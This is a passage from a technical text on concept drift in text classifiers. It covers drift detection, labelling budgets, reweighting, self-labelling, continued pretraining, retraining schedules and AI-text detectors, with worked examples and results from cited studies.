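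Later tests were less favourable. In *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues built streams from standard non-text data sets and controlled what changed between one block of 250 cases and the next. On electricity prices, DDM combined with a nearest-neighbour classifier raised an alarm in 96% of runs when the labels changed. But it also raised false alarms in an average of 5.4 of the 7 stretches where nothing had changed, so an alarm was weak evidence of a change in the labels.

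The same paper shows formally that detecting a change in P(X) is equivalent to testing whether the text and the date are statistically independent, and that a universal detector exists for this, one that works for any distribution given enough data. Detecting a change in P(Y|X) requires testing whether the label and the date are independent once the text is known. The paper also shows that no universal detector exists for this, even with labels. Detection is possible only with assumptions about the data, such as that they follow a particular kind of distribution.

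Error monitors can also miss a change because the model is too simple. A classifier that counts words and ignores their order gives the same label to "the buyer sued the seller" and "the seller sued the buyer". If the two sentences are equally common and have opposite labels, the classifier is wrong on half of them. If a new rule then swaps the labels, its error rate stays the same although every label has changed. Hinder and colleagues prove that any class of models with limited complexity misses some changes in this way. They also prove that, conversely, a change in the texts alone can force such a model to change.

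Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, consider the error rate a reasonable signal for deciding when to update a model, but generally unsuitable for finding out whether the world has changed. An error alarm is therefore a reason to start the decomposition described earlier, which can attribute the loss to changes in the texts or in the labels.

### Comparing texts without labels

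A two-sample test checks whether two groups of documents could have come from the same distribution. The analyst first turns each document into an embedding and then measures how far apart the groups are. One measure is the energy distance, which Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnosing Concept Drift with Visual Analytics*, calculate as

d = (2A − B − C) / 2A

where A is the average distance between an early document and a later one, B is the average distance within the early group, and C is the average within the later group. Suppose that each embedding is a single number, the early documents are at 0 and 2, and the later ones are at 4 and 6. Then A is 4, and B and C are both 1 (counting each document's zero distance to itself), so d = 6/8 = 0.75. If the later documents were also at 0 and 2, all three averages would be 1 and d would be 0.

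To test whether a distance could be due to chance, the analyst shuffles the dates among the documents many times and recalculates d after each shuffle. If the real value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the difference is significant at the 5% level. The kernel two-sample test works similarly but uses a different measure, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

Another option is to test each dimension of the embedding separately with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With 768 dimensions and a 5% threshold for each, about 38 would appear to have changed by chance. The usual correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0065% for each dimension and makes small changes hard to detect.

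The analyst can apply the same tests to the classifier's outputs, such as the probability it gives to each category. This takes less data, because a ten-category classifier produces only ten numbers per document. Changes in wording that don't affect the outputs also won't set off an alarm. But the outputs may stay the same when the classifier treats an unfamiliar kind of document as a familiar one, and an alarm would be useful then.

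The period classifier from the decomposition, trained to tell old texts from new, can also serve as a detector. An AUC near 0.5 on held-out documents means it could not tell the two periods apart. A higher value means the texts have changed, and the words the classifier relies on show how.

### When every label flips

All of these methods have the same limit, which a small example can prove. An office receives 60 applications of kind A and 40 of kind B every month. It accepts A and rejects B, and its classifier has learned to do the same. Then a new rule reverses both decisions.

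| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Applications of kind A | 60, all accepted | 60, all rejected |
| Applications of kind B | 40, all rejected | 40, all accepted |
| Classifier's answers | 60 accept, 40 reject | 60 accept, 40 reject |
| Accuracy | 100% | 0% |

The texts are the same in both columns, so anything calculated from them is also the same, including the embeddings, the classifier's answers and its confidence in those answers. A text-only method can therefore do no better than guess which column it has been given, however many applications it receives. With labels, the first decision after the change would already expose a problem.

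The argument also holds for less extreme changes, as long as P(X) stays the same. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirms this in simulations of pure concept drift, where no label-free measure changed at all. A classifier's uncertainty doesn't help either. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves that under strict concept shift, no statistic computed only from a fixed model's error predictions for individual cases can detect the shift better than chance.

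After *Alice*, the US patent office withdrew its approval of some patent applications whose texts had not changed. This is a real example of concept shift that no test on the texts alone could have revealed.

Some researchers claim to track P(Y|X) without labels. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) proposes an indirect method, which can work only when the texts change along with the labels. The two often change together because applicants adapt to new rules, but an alarm triggered by the texts is then evidence about the applicants' wording, not about the rule.

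### Alarms over harmless changes

Text-only methods can also give false alarms. If an office starts adding the line "Submitted through the new portal" to every application, a period classifier can assign every application to the right period, while a subject classifier that ignores the line stays as accurate as before. The new names that spread through the Reddit forums Röttger and Pierrehumbert studied were a milder case. With enough documents, even a trivial change in wording becomes statistically significant, so a low p-value doesn't show how much accuracy the subject classifier has lost.

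Yang and colleagues' study of research papers shows that the size of a change in the texts is only loosely related to the loss of accuracy. They built DriftVis, a program that displays changes in a stream of data and lets an analyst update the classifier. Their text data were 7,926 papers from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, published from 2000 to 2019. They represented each paper by the words in its title, abstract and introduction, reduced to ten dimensions. A classifier trained on papers from 2000–2003 sorted them into ten topics with 75% accuracy.

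The program grouped similar papers into clusters and calculated a "drift degree", the average energy distance between new and training papers in the same cluster. When the drift degree rose, a machine-learning researcher examined the new papers and added models trained on some of them.

| Papers | Drift degree before update | Drift degree after update | Accuracy before update | Accuracy after update |
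|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2007 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 73% | 75% |
| 2012–2015 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 58% | 74% |
| 2016–2018 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 59% | 73% |

The drift degree was almost the same in 2007 and 2015, but the 2007 update raised accuracy by 2 points and the 2015 update by 16. An operator who saw only the drift degree could not have known which alarm was urgent. The drift degree fell after each update, but this is not independent evidence that the update worked, because the new papers had been added to the training data used for the comparison.

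This also did not test concept shift. The topic labels came from a statistical topic model of the papers' own words, and one of the researchers checked the ambiguous cases, so the labelling standard was roughly constant over all 20 years. Yang and colleagues say their method cannot detect a change in P(Y|X) alone until the correct labels are available.

They tested the detector separately on two artificial data sets, each with 99 planted changes. On average, it found 97.9 of them on time in one set and 77.5 in the other. They suggest that the energy distance responds mainly to shifts in the average and less to changes in spread.

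### Trials on streams of text

A more basic problem in the wider literature on text is that researchers rarely know when a real change happened. Garcia and colleagues reviewed 48 papers on changing text streams, published from 2018 to August 2024. About half of the methods update the model regularly without testing for a change, and only one data set had labelled changes.

That data set consists of tweets about a football match between a Brazilian and a Chilean team. A word-list classifier scored the tweets' sentiment, and the detectors looked for changes in it as the Brazilian team fell behind and then scored three goals. ADWIN was the most precise, with a delay of about two minutes and one false alarm. But a goal made happy tweets more common without changing what their words meant, so even the one labelled data set tests something closer to label shift than to concept shift.

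In another trial from the review, researchers compared ADWIN, DDM, EDDM and a fourth error monitor on fake product reviews. They created changes by cutting the date-ordered reviews into five pieces and rearranging them. The classifiers that used ADWIN or EDDM were the most accurate, which shows that the alarms were useful for updating a model, but not that they were correct. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) argues more generally that better accuracy with a detector does not prove that the detector found real drift. Training on recent data may help whenever it happens. A fairer control would update a second model equally often on random dates.

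A newer comparison used tweets from the COVID-19 pandemic and the 2020 US election. *Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models* (2025) reports that sentiment accuracy fell by up to 23.4% during the pandemic and 15.6% in election week. These are the detection rates:

| Method | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Distance between average word-frequency vectors | 75% |
| MMD | 75% |
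| Change in the sizes of clusters | 75% |
| Distance between sentence embeddings | 25% |
| The paper's own method | 100% |

Simple word frequencies did as well as MMD and better than sentence embeddings, which is plausible for events that bring new vocabulary. But every rate is a multiple of 25%, so the comparison may be based on as few as four cases. The paper also reports its own method's sensitivity as a drop in accuracy, which requires labels, and the other methods' sensitivity as distances between texts. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about which method to choose.

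*DetAIL* (2022) describes an earlier study in which Feldhans and colleagues tried three statistical tests, including the kernel and Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, on document embeddings. They concluded that text needs detectors designed for such high-dimensional data. A test for concept shift would need to hold the documents constant while changing the labelling standard, and none of these trials on text did so.

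### Monitoring within subject codes

Structured metadata can remove some false alarms before anyone collects labels. Comparing old and new texts within each subject code prevents false alarms caused by the growth of one field. Yang and colleagues used clusters for a similar reason, after finding that one month of weather records looked very different from a full year of training data that already covered that month's weather. Subject codes serve the same purpose without a clustering algorithm, provided that their definitions have not changed.

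The codes are even more useful for deciding which documents to label. Suppose a classifier is 62% accurate in every field, and its accuracy drops to 52% in a field that supplies a tenth of all documents. Overall accuracy falls by one point, to 61%. An analyst who samples randomly from all documents would need about 37,000 labels from each period to detect the change reliably, by the formula below, but only about 380 if the samples come from the affected field.

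The calculation uses the same standard error as DDM. With n labelled documents from each period, the standard error of the difference between two accuracies a₀ and a₁ is

√([a₀(1−a₀) + a₁(1−a₁)] / n)

A common requirement is a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. The true difference d must then be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the first condition and 0.84 for the second). Solving for n gives

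n = [a₀(1−a₀) + a₁(1−a₁)] × (2.8/d)²

For a fall of five points within one group, d is 0.05:

| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Labels needed from each period |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | about 680 |
| 80% | 75% | about 1,090 |
| 62% | 57% | about 1,510 |

The accuracy in the last row is close to that of the patent acceptance classifiers. If an analyst knows the earlier accuracy from a very large sample, about 750 new labels are enough. With 200 labels from each period, the analyst could reliably detect only a fall of about 14 points or more.

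Checking many groups requires more labels for each group. With nine subclasses and a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 37%. Keeping the overall risk at 5% raises the requirement in the last row to about 2,500 labels per subclass and period. Repeating the test every month also increases the overall risk.

These numbers do not grow with the size of the stream, so sampling is much cheaper than labelling a fixed share of it. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* estimates that labelling 0.5% of all tweets to monitor hate speech would cost $50,000 a day, at 50 tweets per dollar. At that price, 1,500 labels cost $30. Judging a patent application costs far more than labelling a tweet, but sampling saves money in the same way.

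Analysts should label a random sample of documents from each combination of subject code and date. If they label only the documents that triggered a text alarm, they will miss any change in standards that did not change the texts. To calculate overall accuracy from samples of equal size, they have to weight each group by its share of all documents and use the same weights in both periods.

### Labels that arrive years late

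Error monitors such as DDM assume that the correct label arrives soon after the prediction. *STUDD* (2021) points out that labels may come late, only for some documents, or never. Patent outcomes usually take years to arrive, and this delay adds to the time needed to collect enough of them.

Suppose a field receives 125 applications a month and every outcome takes two years. A classifier becomes five percentage points less accurate on applications filed from January 2020 onwards. The field receives 1,500 of these applications by the end of 2020, and the last of their outcomes arrive at the end of 2022, three years after the extra errors began.

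The delay matters much less when the cause is a new labelling standard, because examiners apply it immediately to applications already waiting. A monitor that sorts outcomes by decision date can detect the change within months. Sorting by filing date is the right choice for problems with new wording, so a monitor needs both dates.

The first outcomes from a new filing year come from applications decided quickly, so a monitor should compare them only with earlier applications decided equally fast.

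While official outcomes are missing, an organisation can pay experts to label a small sample of new documents. It can mix in older documents with known outcomes, hiding all the dates, to measure how closely the experts match official decisions. For patents, the experts would also need the prior art that existed when each application was filed. Their labels can reveal that a classifier is failing on new kinds of text, but not a change in the official standard that they have not heard about, because they will go on labelling by the old one.

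## Trials of retraining and other corrections

A correction works only if it addresses the part of the distribution that changed. Reweighting old examples can compensate for a change in which texts arrive, but if the labeling rule has changed, reweighting only fits the classifier more closely to the old rule.

| What changed | Possible correction | New information it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of texts | Reweight the old examples | Unlabelled new texts |
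| The category frequencies | Rescale the predicted probabilities | The new frequencies, or unlabelled texts to estimate them |
| The vocabulary | Continued pretraining or self-labelling | Unlabelled new texts |
| The label for the same text | Retrain, or supply the new rule | New labels, a written rule, or a trend that continues |

Real archives often need several of these corrections at once. *Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation* (2026) gives the example of clinical and legal documents, where practices, conventions and disease frequencies all change, and a different kind of shift can dominate in each period.

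### New weights for old examples

Training normally minimises the average penalty on the old documents. Suppose the old and new texts have frequencies p(x) and q(x), and P(Y|X) is the same in both periods. A weight of q(x)/p(x) on each old document then turns the old average into the new one:

Σ p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × penalty(x) = Σ q(x) × penalty(x)

The period classifier from the decomposition can supply the weights. If it was trained on equal numbers of old and new documents, q(x)/p(x) equals π(x)/(1−π(x)). An old document with π = 0.5 gets a weight of 1, one with π = 0.9 gets 9, and one with π = 0.99 gets 99. These weights have no upper limit, unlike the weights for the shared distribution, which cannot exceed 1.

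Reweighting old documents would have different effects in the two invented archives that produced identical train-test matrices. In one, the share of the first kind of document fell from 90% to 10%, so an old document of that kind gets a weight of 0.1/0.9 = 0.11, and one of the second kind gets 0.9/0.1 = 9. A classifier retrained with these weights could approach the later model's 86% accuracy without new labels. In the other archive, only the labels changed, so every weight is 1 and retraining reproduces the old classifier, with its 54% accuracy.

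Even in the favourable case, reweighting reduces the effective sample size. Among 1,000 old documents, only 100 are of the second kind, and they now carry 90% of the weight. By the standard formula, (Σw)²/Σw², the reweighted set is about as informative as 123 equally weighted documents. Reweighting also does nothing for texts that never occurred in the old period. It matters most for simple models that can do well on one kind of document only by doing worse on another. A large network that already classifies both kinds well may gain little.

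*Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested a different weighting strategy as an extra fine-tuning step after existing training methods. The extra step raised accuracy for most of them, but the task was to classify school portraits, so the result is weak evidence about text.

### Correcting the category frequencies

For label shift, the rule used earlier for the phrase that changed fields is enough. The difficulty is finding the new frequencies. Counting the classifier's answers gives a biased estimate. The spam filter described at the start catches 80% of spam and wrongly flags about 2.1% of ordinary mail, so if half of all messages are now spam, it flags only 41.1% of them. The two error rates make it possible to work backwards:

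true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate) = (41.1 − 2.1) / (80 − 2.1) = 50%

A popular alternative, called SLD after its inventors, repeats two steps. It corrects each message's spam probability using the current estimate of the share of spam, then averages the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate. For this filter, the estimate starts at the old share of 5%, rises to 28%, 43% and 47%, and settles at 50%.

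González and colleagues tested both approaches on Amazon reviews of books and electronics. They trained on 5,000 reviews and estimated the share of positive reviews in samples of 500. The table gives the average error of these estimates in percentage points.

| What changed between training and test | Counting the answers | SLD |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positive reviews, by 50 points | 16.6–16.7 | 2.4–2.9 |
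| Product, from books to electronics | 7.0 | 11.5 |
| Product, from electronics to books | 10.7 | 20.0 |

In the last two rows, half of the reviews were positive in both training and test, so no correction was needed. SLD adjusted for unfamiliar wording as if the frequency of positive reviews had changed, which made the estimates much worse. González and colleagues add that no general method can reliably identify which kind of shift has occurred.

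Labeling a small random sample takes little work and guards against large errors in a category's estimated share. With 400 labels, the margin of error for the share is at most about 5 points, which is small enough to detect an error of 20 points. The sample also helps when a new definition turns some ordinary messages into spam without changing any text. SLD cannot detect this change because the filter's outputs stay the same.

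### Newer text or newer labels?

Continued pretraining uses unlabelled text, which is usually plentiful, to update a model for a new period. A developer trains a pretrained language model further on unlabelled text from that period, then fine-tunes it on whatever labels are available.

Luu and colleagues varied the dates of the text and the labels separately. These are F1 scores on the latest test period for two of their tasks:

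| Labels | Continued pretraining | Party of a politician | Type of a scientific term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | None | 48.4 | 57.2 |
| Old | Old text | 47.5 | 66.4 |
| Old | New text | 50.8 | 66.8 |
| New | None | 78.0 | 72.5 |
| New | New text | 78.3 | 76.0 |

For politicians' tweets, new text added 2.4 points, while new labels added 29.6. For scientific terms, continued pretraining helped a good deal, but text from the 1980s and 1990s helped almost as much as text from the 2010s, so most of the gain came from training on scientific prose of any date.

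Yelp reviews were an exception. Further pretraining on 2019 reviews raised the old model's score on that year from 58.3 to 62.3, compared with 60.1 for reviews from 2014. New labels alone had not helped on this task. One would expect this if reviewers' vocabulary had changed slightly but the meaning of a star rating had not.

Röttger and Pierrehumbert ran a similar comparison on Reddit, where the model has to identify which political forum a comment came from. They continued pretraining on a million comments from two news forums, taken either from all 36 months or only from the test month. The scores are average F1.

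| Continued pretraining | 2,000 labels, mixed dates | 2,000 labels, same month | 20,000 labels, mixed dates | 20,000 labels, same month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 37.6 | 43.2 | 45.4 |
| News comments, mixed dates | 39.1 | 40.2 | 43.8 | 46.0 |
| News comments, same month | 39.0 | 40.4 | 43.8 | 46.1 |

The last two rows are nearly identical. Adapting the model to Reddit helped, especially with few labels, but adapting it to the right month added at most 0.2 points. As described earlier, the names in a month's news were of little use for distinguishing the forums.

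Röttger and Pierrehumbert expect better results over decades than over months, and when an event concerns only one category, as regional news would for a classifier of regional news sites. Both expectations are plausible, but in either case the unlabelled text doesn't directly show which party's politicians now support a new bill. A model can learn from it only that the bill exists and which words surround it.

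### Letting the old model label new documents

In self-labelling, a developer trains a model on the old labelled documents and uses it to label the new ones. The developer then trains a second model on both sets together, without anyone checking the machine's labels.

Agarwal and Nenkova compared this with continued pretraining and with new human labels. The table shows RoBERTa's adaptation scores, which measure the average gain in F1 over a model trained only on the oldest labels.

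| | Names in tweets | Negative reviews | Newspaper sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| New human labels | 1.4 | 2.5 | 5.8 |
| Continued pretraining | −0.8 | 0.3 | −1.3 |
| Self-labelling | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Self-labelling gave a significant gain on all three tasks, including with BERT. Continued pretraining gave inconsistent results, partly because each period supplied little text for it. The usual order, pretraining and then fine-tuning, had lowered scores so much that Agarwal and Nenkova added a round of fine-tuning before the pretraining.

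For finding names in tweets, a self-labelled model trained on old human labels and new machine labels did better than a model trained only on new human labels. A model trained on human labels from both periods did better than both. Because the second model lacked the old labels, the first result doesn't show that machine labels are better than human ones.

A model can learn from its own answers because the new texts contain new information. Suppose an old model recognises complaints by the word "refund", and customers have started to call bad products "scammy". Of 600 new complaints containing "scammy", 400 also contain "refund". The old model labels those 400 correctly, so a second model trained on its labels can learn that "scammy" signals a complaint and recognise the other 200.

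The same mechanism preserves an outdated rule. After *Alice*, a classifier trained on earlier decisions would still have labelled the meal-planning application as eligible, along with every similar application in the backlog. A second model trained on these labels would then learn the superseded rule from even more examples. Keeping only the first model's high-confidence labels does not prevent this, because the model can assign high confidence to labels that follow the old rule.

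The trial cannot show how serious this problem is, because the correct labels in its tasks should not depend on the date. However, on newspaper sections, the task most exposed to concept shift, self-labelling recovered only about a sixth of the gain from human labels, which suggests the problem may be serious.

### Using only the past

The corrections described so far need at least some text from the new period. A more ambitious aim is to train a model on dated examples so that it stays accurate on years not covered by its training data. Yao and colleagues tested 13 methods on the Wild-Time collection. They tested 11 of these on text, because the other two work only on images.

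Ordinary training pools all the years up to the cutoff. Incremental fine-tuning trains on them in order, ending with the most recent. Three variants, EWC, SI and A-GEM, add safeguards against forgetting the earlier years. Another group of methods are meant to find features that are equally useful in every period. CORAL-T, GroupDRO-T and IRM-T treat successive windows of time as separate groups and aim to make the model work the same way across them, while LISA and mixup blend pairs of training examples. SWA averages versions of the model from different points in training.

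| Method | arXiv titles, accuracy on later years | News headlines, accuracy on later years |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 45.9% | 70.4% |
| Incremental fine-tuning | 50.3% | 69.6% |
| EWC | 50.4% | 69.4% |
| SI | 50.2% | 70.5% |
| A-GEM | 50.3% | 70.2% |
| LISA | 47.8% | 70.0% |
| mixup | 45.1% | 71.2% |
| CORAL-T | 42.3% | 70.1% |
| GroupDRO-T | 39.1% | 69.5% |
| IRM-T | 35.8% | 70.2% |
| SWA | 44.4% | 71.0% |

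On arXiv, ordinary training scored 7.8 points lower on later years than on the years it was trained on. Incremental fine-tuning gained 4.4 points over ordinary training, more than half the size of that drop. The safeguards against forgetting made no difference. On headlines, all 11 methods scored within two points of one another, and ordinary training alone varied by more than a point between runs.

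It makes sense that the methods that look for stable features did poorly, given that the phrase "neural network attack" moved from security to machine learning. A method that penalises unstable features would discourage the model from using the phrase at all. Incremental fine-tuning lets the model learn which category the phrase indicated most recently, which is more useful as long as next year resembles this year. Fine-tuning also picks up the most recent category frequencies, so the gain on arXiv could just as easily come from adapting to label shift as from adapting to concept shift.

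A newer study reaches a similar conclusion with different methods. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, saved a copy of a model after training on each period and tried to construct a better model for the future from the copies alone. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. One approach averages the parameters of past copies. Another extends their latest movement:

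future parameters = latest + α × (latest − previous)

If a parameter went from 0.4 to 0.5 and α is 1, the forecast is 0.6. The tasks included tagging news articles and sorting academic papers into categories, and the models had up to 770 million parameters. No method consistently beat the latest copy. The best value of α was sometimes negative, so a step back towards the past would have worked better than a step forward. The only method that consistently did no harm was to shrink all of the latest copy's parameters slightly.

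Part of the problem is that two networks can compute the same function with very different parameters, so the parameters can change from one copy to the next without following any trend in the data. Madaan and colleagues also criticise some earlier studies for using future data to choose their settings.

### The year as an input

A model that receives the date with each document can, in principle, learn that the same text deserved one label in 2012 and another in 2016. A small model shows what this requires. Let s be 1 if a title contains a certain phrase and 0 if not, and let t be the year:

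log-odds of the label = a + b·s + c·t + d·s·t

The term c·t shifts every title's odds equally, so it captures changes in category frequencies or in general strictness. Only d·s·t lets the phrase's weight change over time. A neural network can learn such interactions without anyone specifying them, but it needs enough labelled examples of similar texts from several years.

A model that uses the year as a feature is difficult to apply to the next year. If it treats years as separate categories, a new year has no training examples and its effect is undefined. If it treats the year as a number, it extends the trend it found in earlier years. Suppose 80% of titles with the phrase were security papers in 2018, 70% in 2019, 60% in 2020 and 50% in 2021. A straight line predicts 20% for 2024 and −10% for 2027. Using log-odds avoids impossible values but still assumes that the trend continues. Eligibility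 rejections of patent applications, for example, rose after *Alice* but fell sharply after the guidance of January 2019, which no trend fitted to the years before 2019 would have predicted.

The trials on text are not encouraging. The two patent studies described earlier found at most a small benefit from adding a filing year or date. Röttger and Pierrehumbert mention a version of BERT by Hofmann and colleagues that used social and temporal information. It improved sentiment analysis, but its developers did not compare its performance across periods. According to Madaan and colleagues, one method that extrapolates from the date needs specialised models that accept time as an input, so it cannot use standard pretrained models.

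In a simple, decisive trial, researchers could train a model on the years up to 2014 and test it on 2015 with the true year, with 2014 in its place, and with no year. If the true year gave no better results than 2014, the model would have learned nothing useful about the direction of change.

### How far back should the training data go?

Including older documents makes the training set larger, but some of them are outdated. In this invented case, each year supplies the same number of labelled documents. The limited number of examples adds 12/√k points of error, where k is the number of years in the training set, and outdated examples add 1.5 points for each year of their average age. The last column assumes ten times as many documents a year.

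| Years of training data | Error from too few examples | Error from outdated examples | Total | Total with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 0.0 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 0.8 | 9.2 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 4.1 |
| 8 | 4.2 | 5.3 | 9.5 | 6.6 |

The best of these windows is four years for the small archive and two years for the large one. The same reasoning explains why rare subject headings benefited from older biomedical articles for longer than common ones did, since even a large archive contains few examples of a rare heading.

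The Reddit experiments allow a rough estimate of how much recent labels help. BERT scored 45.4 when trained on 20,000 labelled comments from the month of the test. When trained on comments drawn evenly from all 36 months, it scored 43.2 with 20,000 comments, 44.7 with 40,000 and 46.7 with 80,000. So 20,000 labels from the test month were about as useful as 50,000 of mixed dates. But a model in use never has labels from the month it is about to classify. With labels one month old, the advantage shrank to about 1%, equivalent to only a quarter more data. These figures somewhat understate the value of recent labels, because the mixed comments included some from the test month and later.

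An organisation can choose its training window by trying several on past data. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *HyperTime*, propose a way to do this for any training setting. They score each candidate on validation sets from successive periods. Among those whose average error is within a small tolerance of the best, they pick the one with the lowest error in its worst period. Suppose one window has errors of 14%, 19% and 26%, and another has 18%, 20% and 22%. The averages are 19.7% and 20.0%, so both qualify if the tolerance is 2% of the best average, and the method picks the second because its highest error is 22% rather than 26%.

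The procedure lets a model train on documents from after the validation period as well as before it. Training only on earlier documents is a safer way to choose a window, because it matches real use.

If a rule changed on a known date, the developer can discard the old labels for the documents that the change affects and keep the rest, rather than compromise between old and new. After *Alice*, for example, old eligibility decisions on business methods would have been misleading, but those on drugs would still have been useful.

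### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

Scheduled retraining happens at fixed intervals, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem, while triggered retraining happens only when there is evidence of one. Suppose an office classifies 10,000 documents a month, and a new rule takes effect at the start of a month and raises the error rate by 5 percentage points, adding 500 errors a month.

| Policy | Average time until retraining | Extra errors |
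|---|---|---|
| Retrain every year | 6.5 months | 3,250 |
| Retrain every quarter | 2 months | 1,000 |
| Check accuracy monthly and retrain after an alarm | 1.25 months | 625 |

The last row assumes that each check has an 80% chance of detecting the problem. For a classifier that was 62% accurate, this level of detection requires about 750 labels a month, or 9,000 a year. If each check has a 5% risk of a false alarm, there is a 46% chance of at least one unnecessary retraining in a year when nothing changes. Quarterly retraining avoids the monitoring but needs enough new labels every quarter to be worthwhile.

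A trigger based only on texts cannot detect a change that affects only the labels. Scheduled retraining eventually corrects for such a change, provided that the new training set contains recent labels. The size of a detected shift in the texts is also a poor guide to how much retraining will help, as Yang and colleagues' trial on research papers showed.

Neither policy is ideal when the date of a change is known. A library that revises its subject headings every year can retrain when the new edition appears, and a patent office can start collecting new labels on the day a court decides a case. Few labels under the new rule are available in the first month after an alarm or a ruling, so a developer may have to wait before retraining or combine the new labels with older ones for unaffected documents.

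Detectors of AI-written text can lag behind new language models for weeks, even when the company selling the detector depends on keeping up. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) tested a commercial detector called Pangram on scientific abstracts written by GPT-5.4, soon after OpenAI released the model in March 2026. Pangram had been nearly perfect on older models, but it flagged only 34% of these abstracts as wholly or partly AI-written. A new version released in May performed substantially better. Pangram reported detecting 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text at the time. Ren and colleagues suggest that different text lengths or unusual prompts may explain the discrepancy.

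### Adapting to documents as they arrive

Test-time adaptation updates a classifier using the same unlabelled documents it has to classify. In June 2026, Ren and colleagues tested it for detecting AI-written text, and part of their trial concerns ordinary change in human writing. A detector needs examples of human prose, but since 2022 it has been hard to prove that a person wrote a new text. Developers therefore rely on older examples, while the way people write keeps changing.

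To measure the effect, the researchers pretended that AI writing had become common after 2010. They trained detectors on human abstracts from 2010 and AI-written versions of them, then tested the detectors on abstracts from 2010 to 2020, which people had certainly written. The table shows the share of human sentences that each detector classified as human.

| Detector | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
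| Fixed, trained on labelled text from 2010 | 85.9% | 73.4% |
| Adapted, without human labels | 90.2% | 89.8% |
| Adapted, with human labels from 2010 | 91.1% | 85.9% |

Under the definition used here, this is concept shift. A style that was rare in human writing in 2010 and common by 2020 points to a human author more strongly than before, so P(Y|X) has changed. Yet the adapted detectors coped without any new human labels, because fresh examples of one category were available. Anyone can produce current AI-written abstracts by asking a language model to rewrite human ones. If α is the share of AI-written text among the new documents, then

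P(AI | x) = α × P(x | AI) / P(x)

The AI examples give P(x | AI), and the unlabelled documents give P(x). Suppose the share of new documents that are AI-written, α, is 40%, and a phrase occurs in 8% of AI documents and 5% of all documents. The chance that a document with the phrase is AI-written is then 0.4 × 0.08 / 0.05 = 64%. The method also has to estimate α, and does so by assuming that some kinds of text come only from AI.

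In the last row of the table, adding the old human labels made the detector less reliable in 2020, as expected if those labels described an outdated style.

The improvement is less clear-cut than it appears from the figures. A detector can recognise more human sentences by flagging fewer sentences as AI, and Ren and colleagues report that the version adapted without human labels was worse at catching AI text. That version also had AI examples based on each test year's abstracts, while the fixed detector had only examples based on 2010 abstracts. Some of the gain may therefore come from the newer AI examples rather than the unlabelled documents.

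Few other archives offer the same opportunity. After a change in patent standards, for example, nobody can generate applications that are certain to be rejected under the new standard. Both categories are therefore uncertain, and the formula has too many unknowns to solve unless someone supplies new decisions for at least one category.

### Updating the instructions of a language model

An instructed language model is easier to correct for concept shift, since a developer can change the written definition of a category without training anything. Prior and colleagues' test on German law comes the closest to a trial of this. Its models gave far more correct answers when they were given the statutes in force on the date of the events.

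That result depends on having the new rule in writing and on its text settling most cases. Patent eligibility has written guidance, but the text does not settle enough cases, since examiners with the same guidance disagreed about similar applications. When the text is not enough, a developer can add a few recent decisions to the prompt as examples. These should postdate the change and include borderline cases, since older examples could teach the model the old rule, just as old training labels could.

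A developer can test new instructions by scoring the model with both the old and the new instructions on backlog documents that have decisions under both rules. The new instructions should raise agreement with the new decisions and lower agreement with the old ones wherever the two differ. If they raise both, they probably just describe the task more clearly. If they change neither, the model may still be applying what it learned in pretraining.
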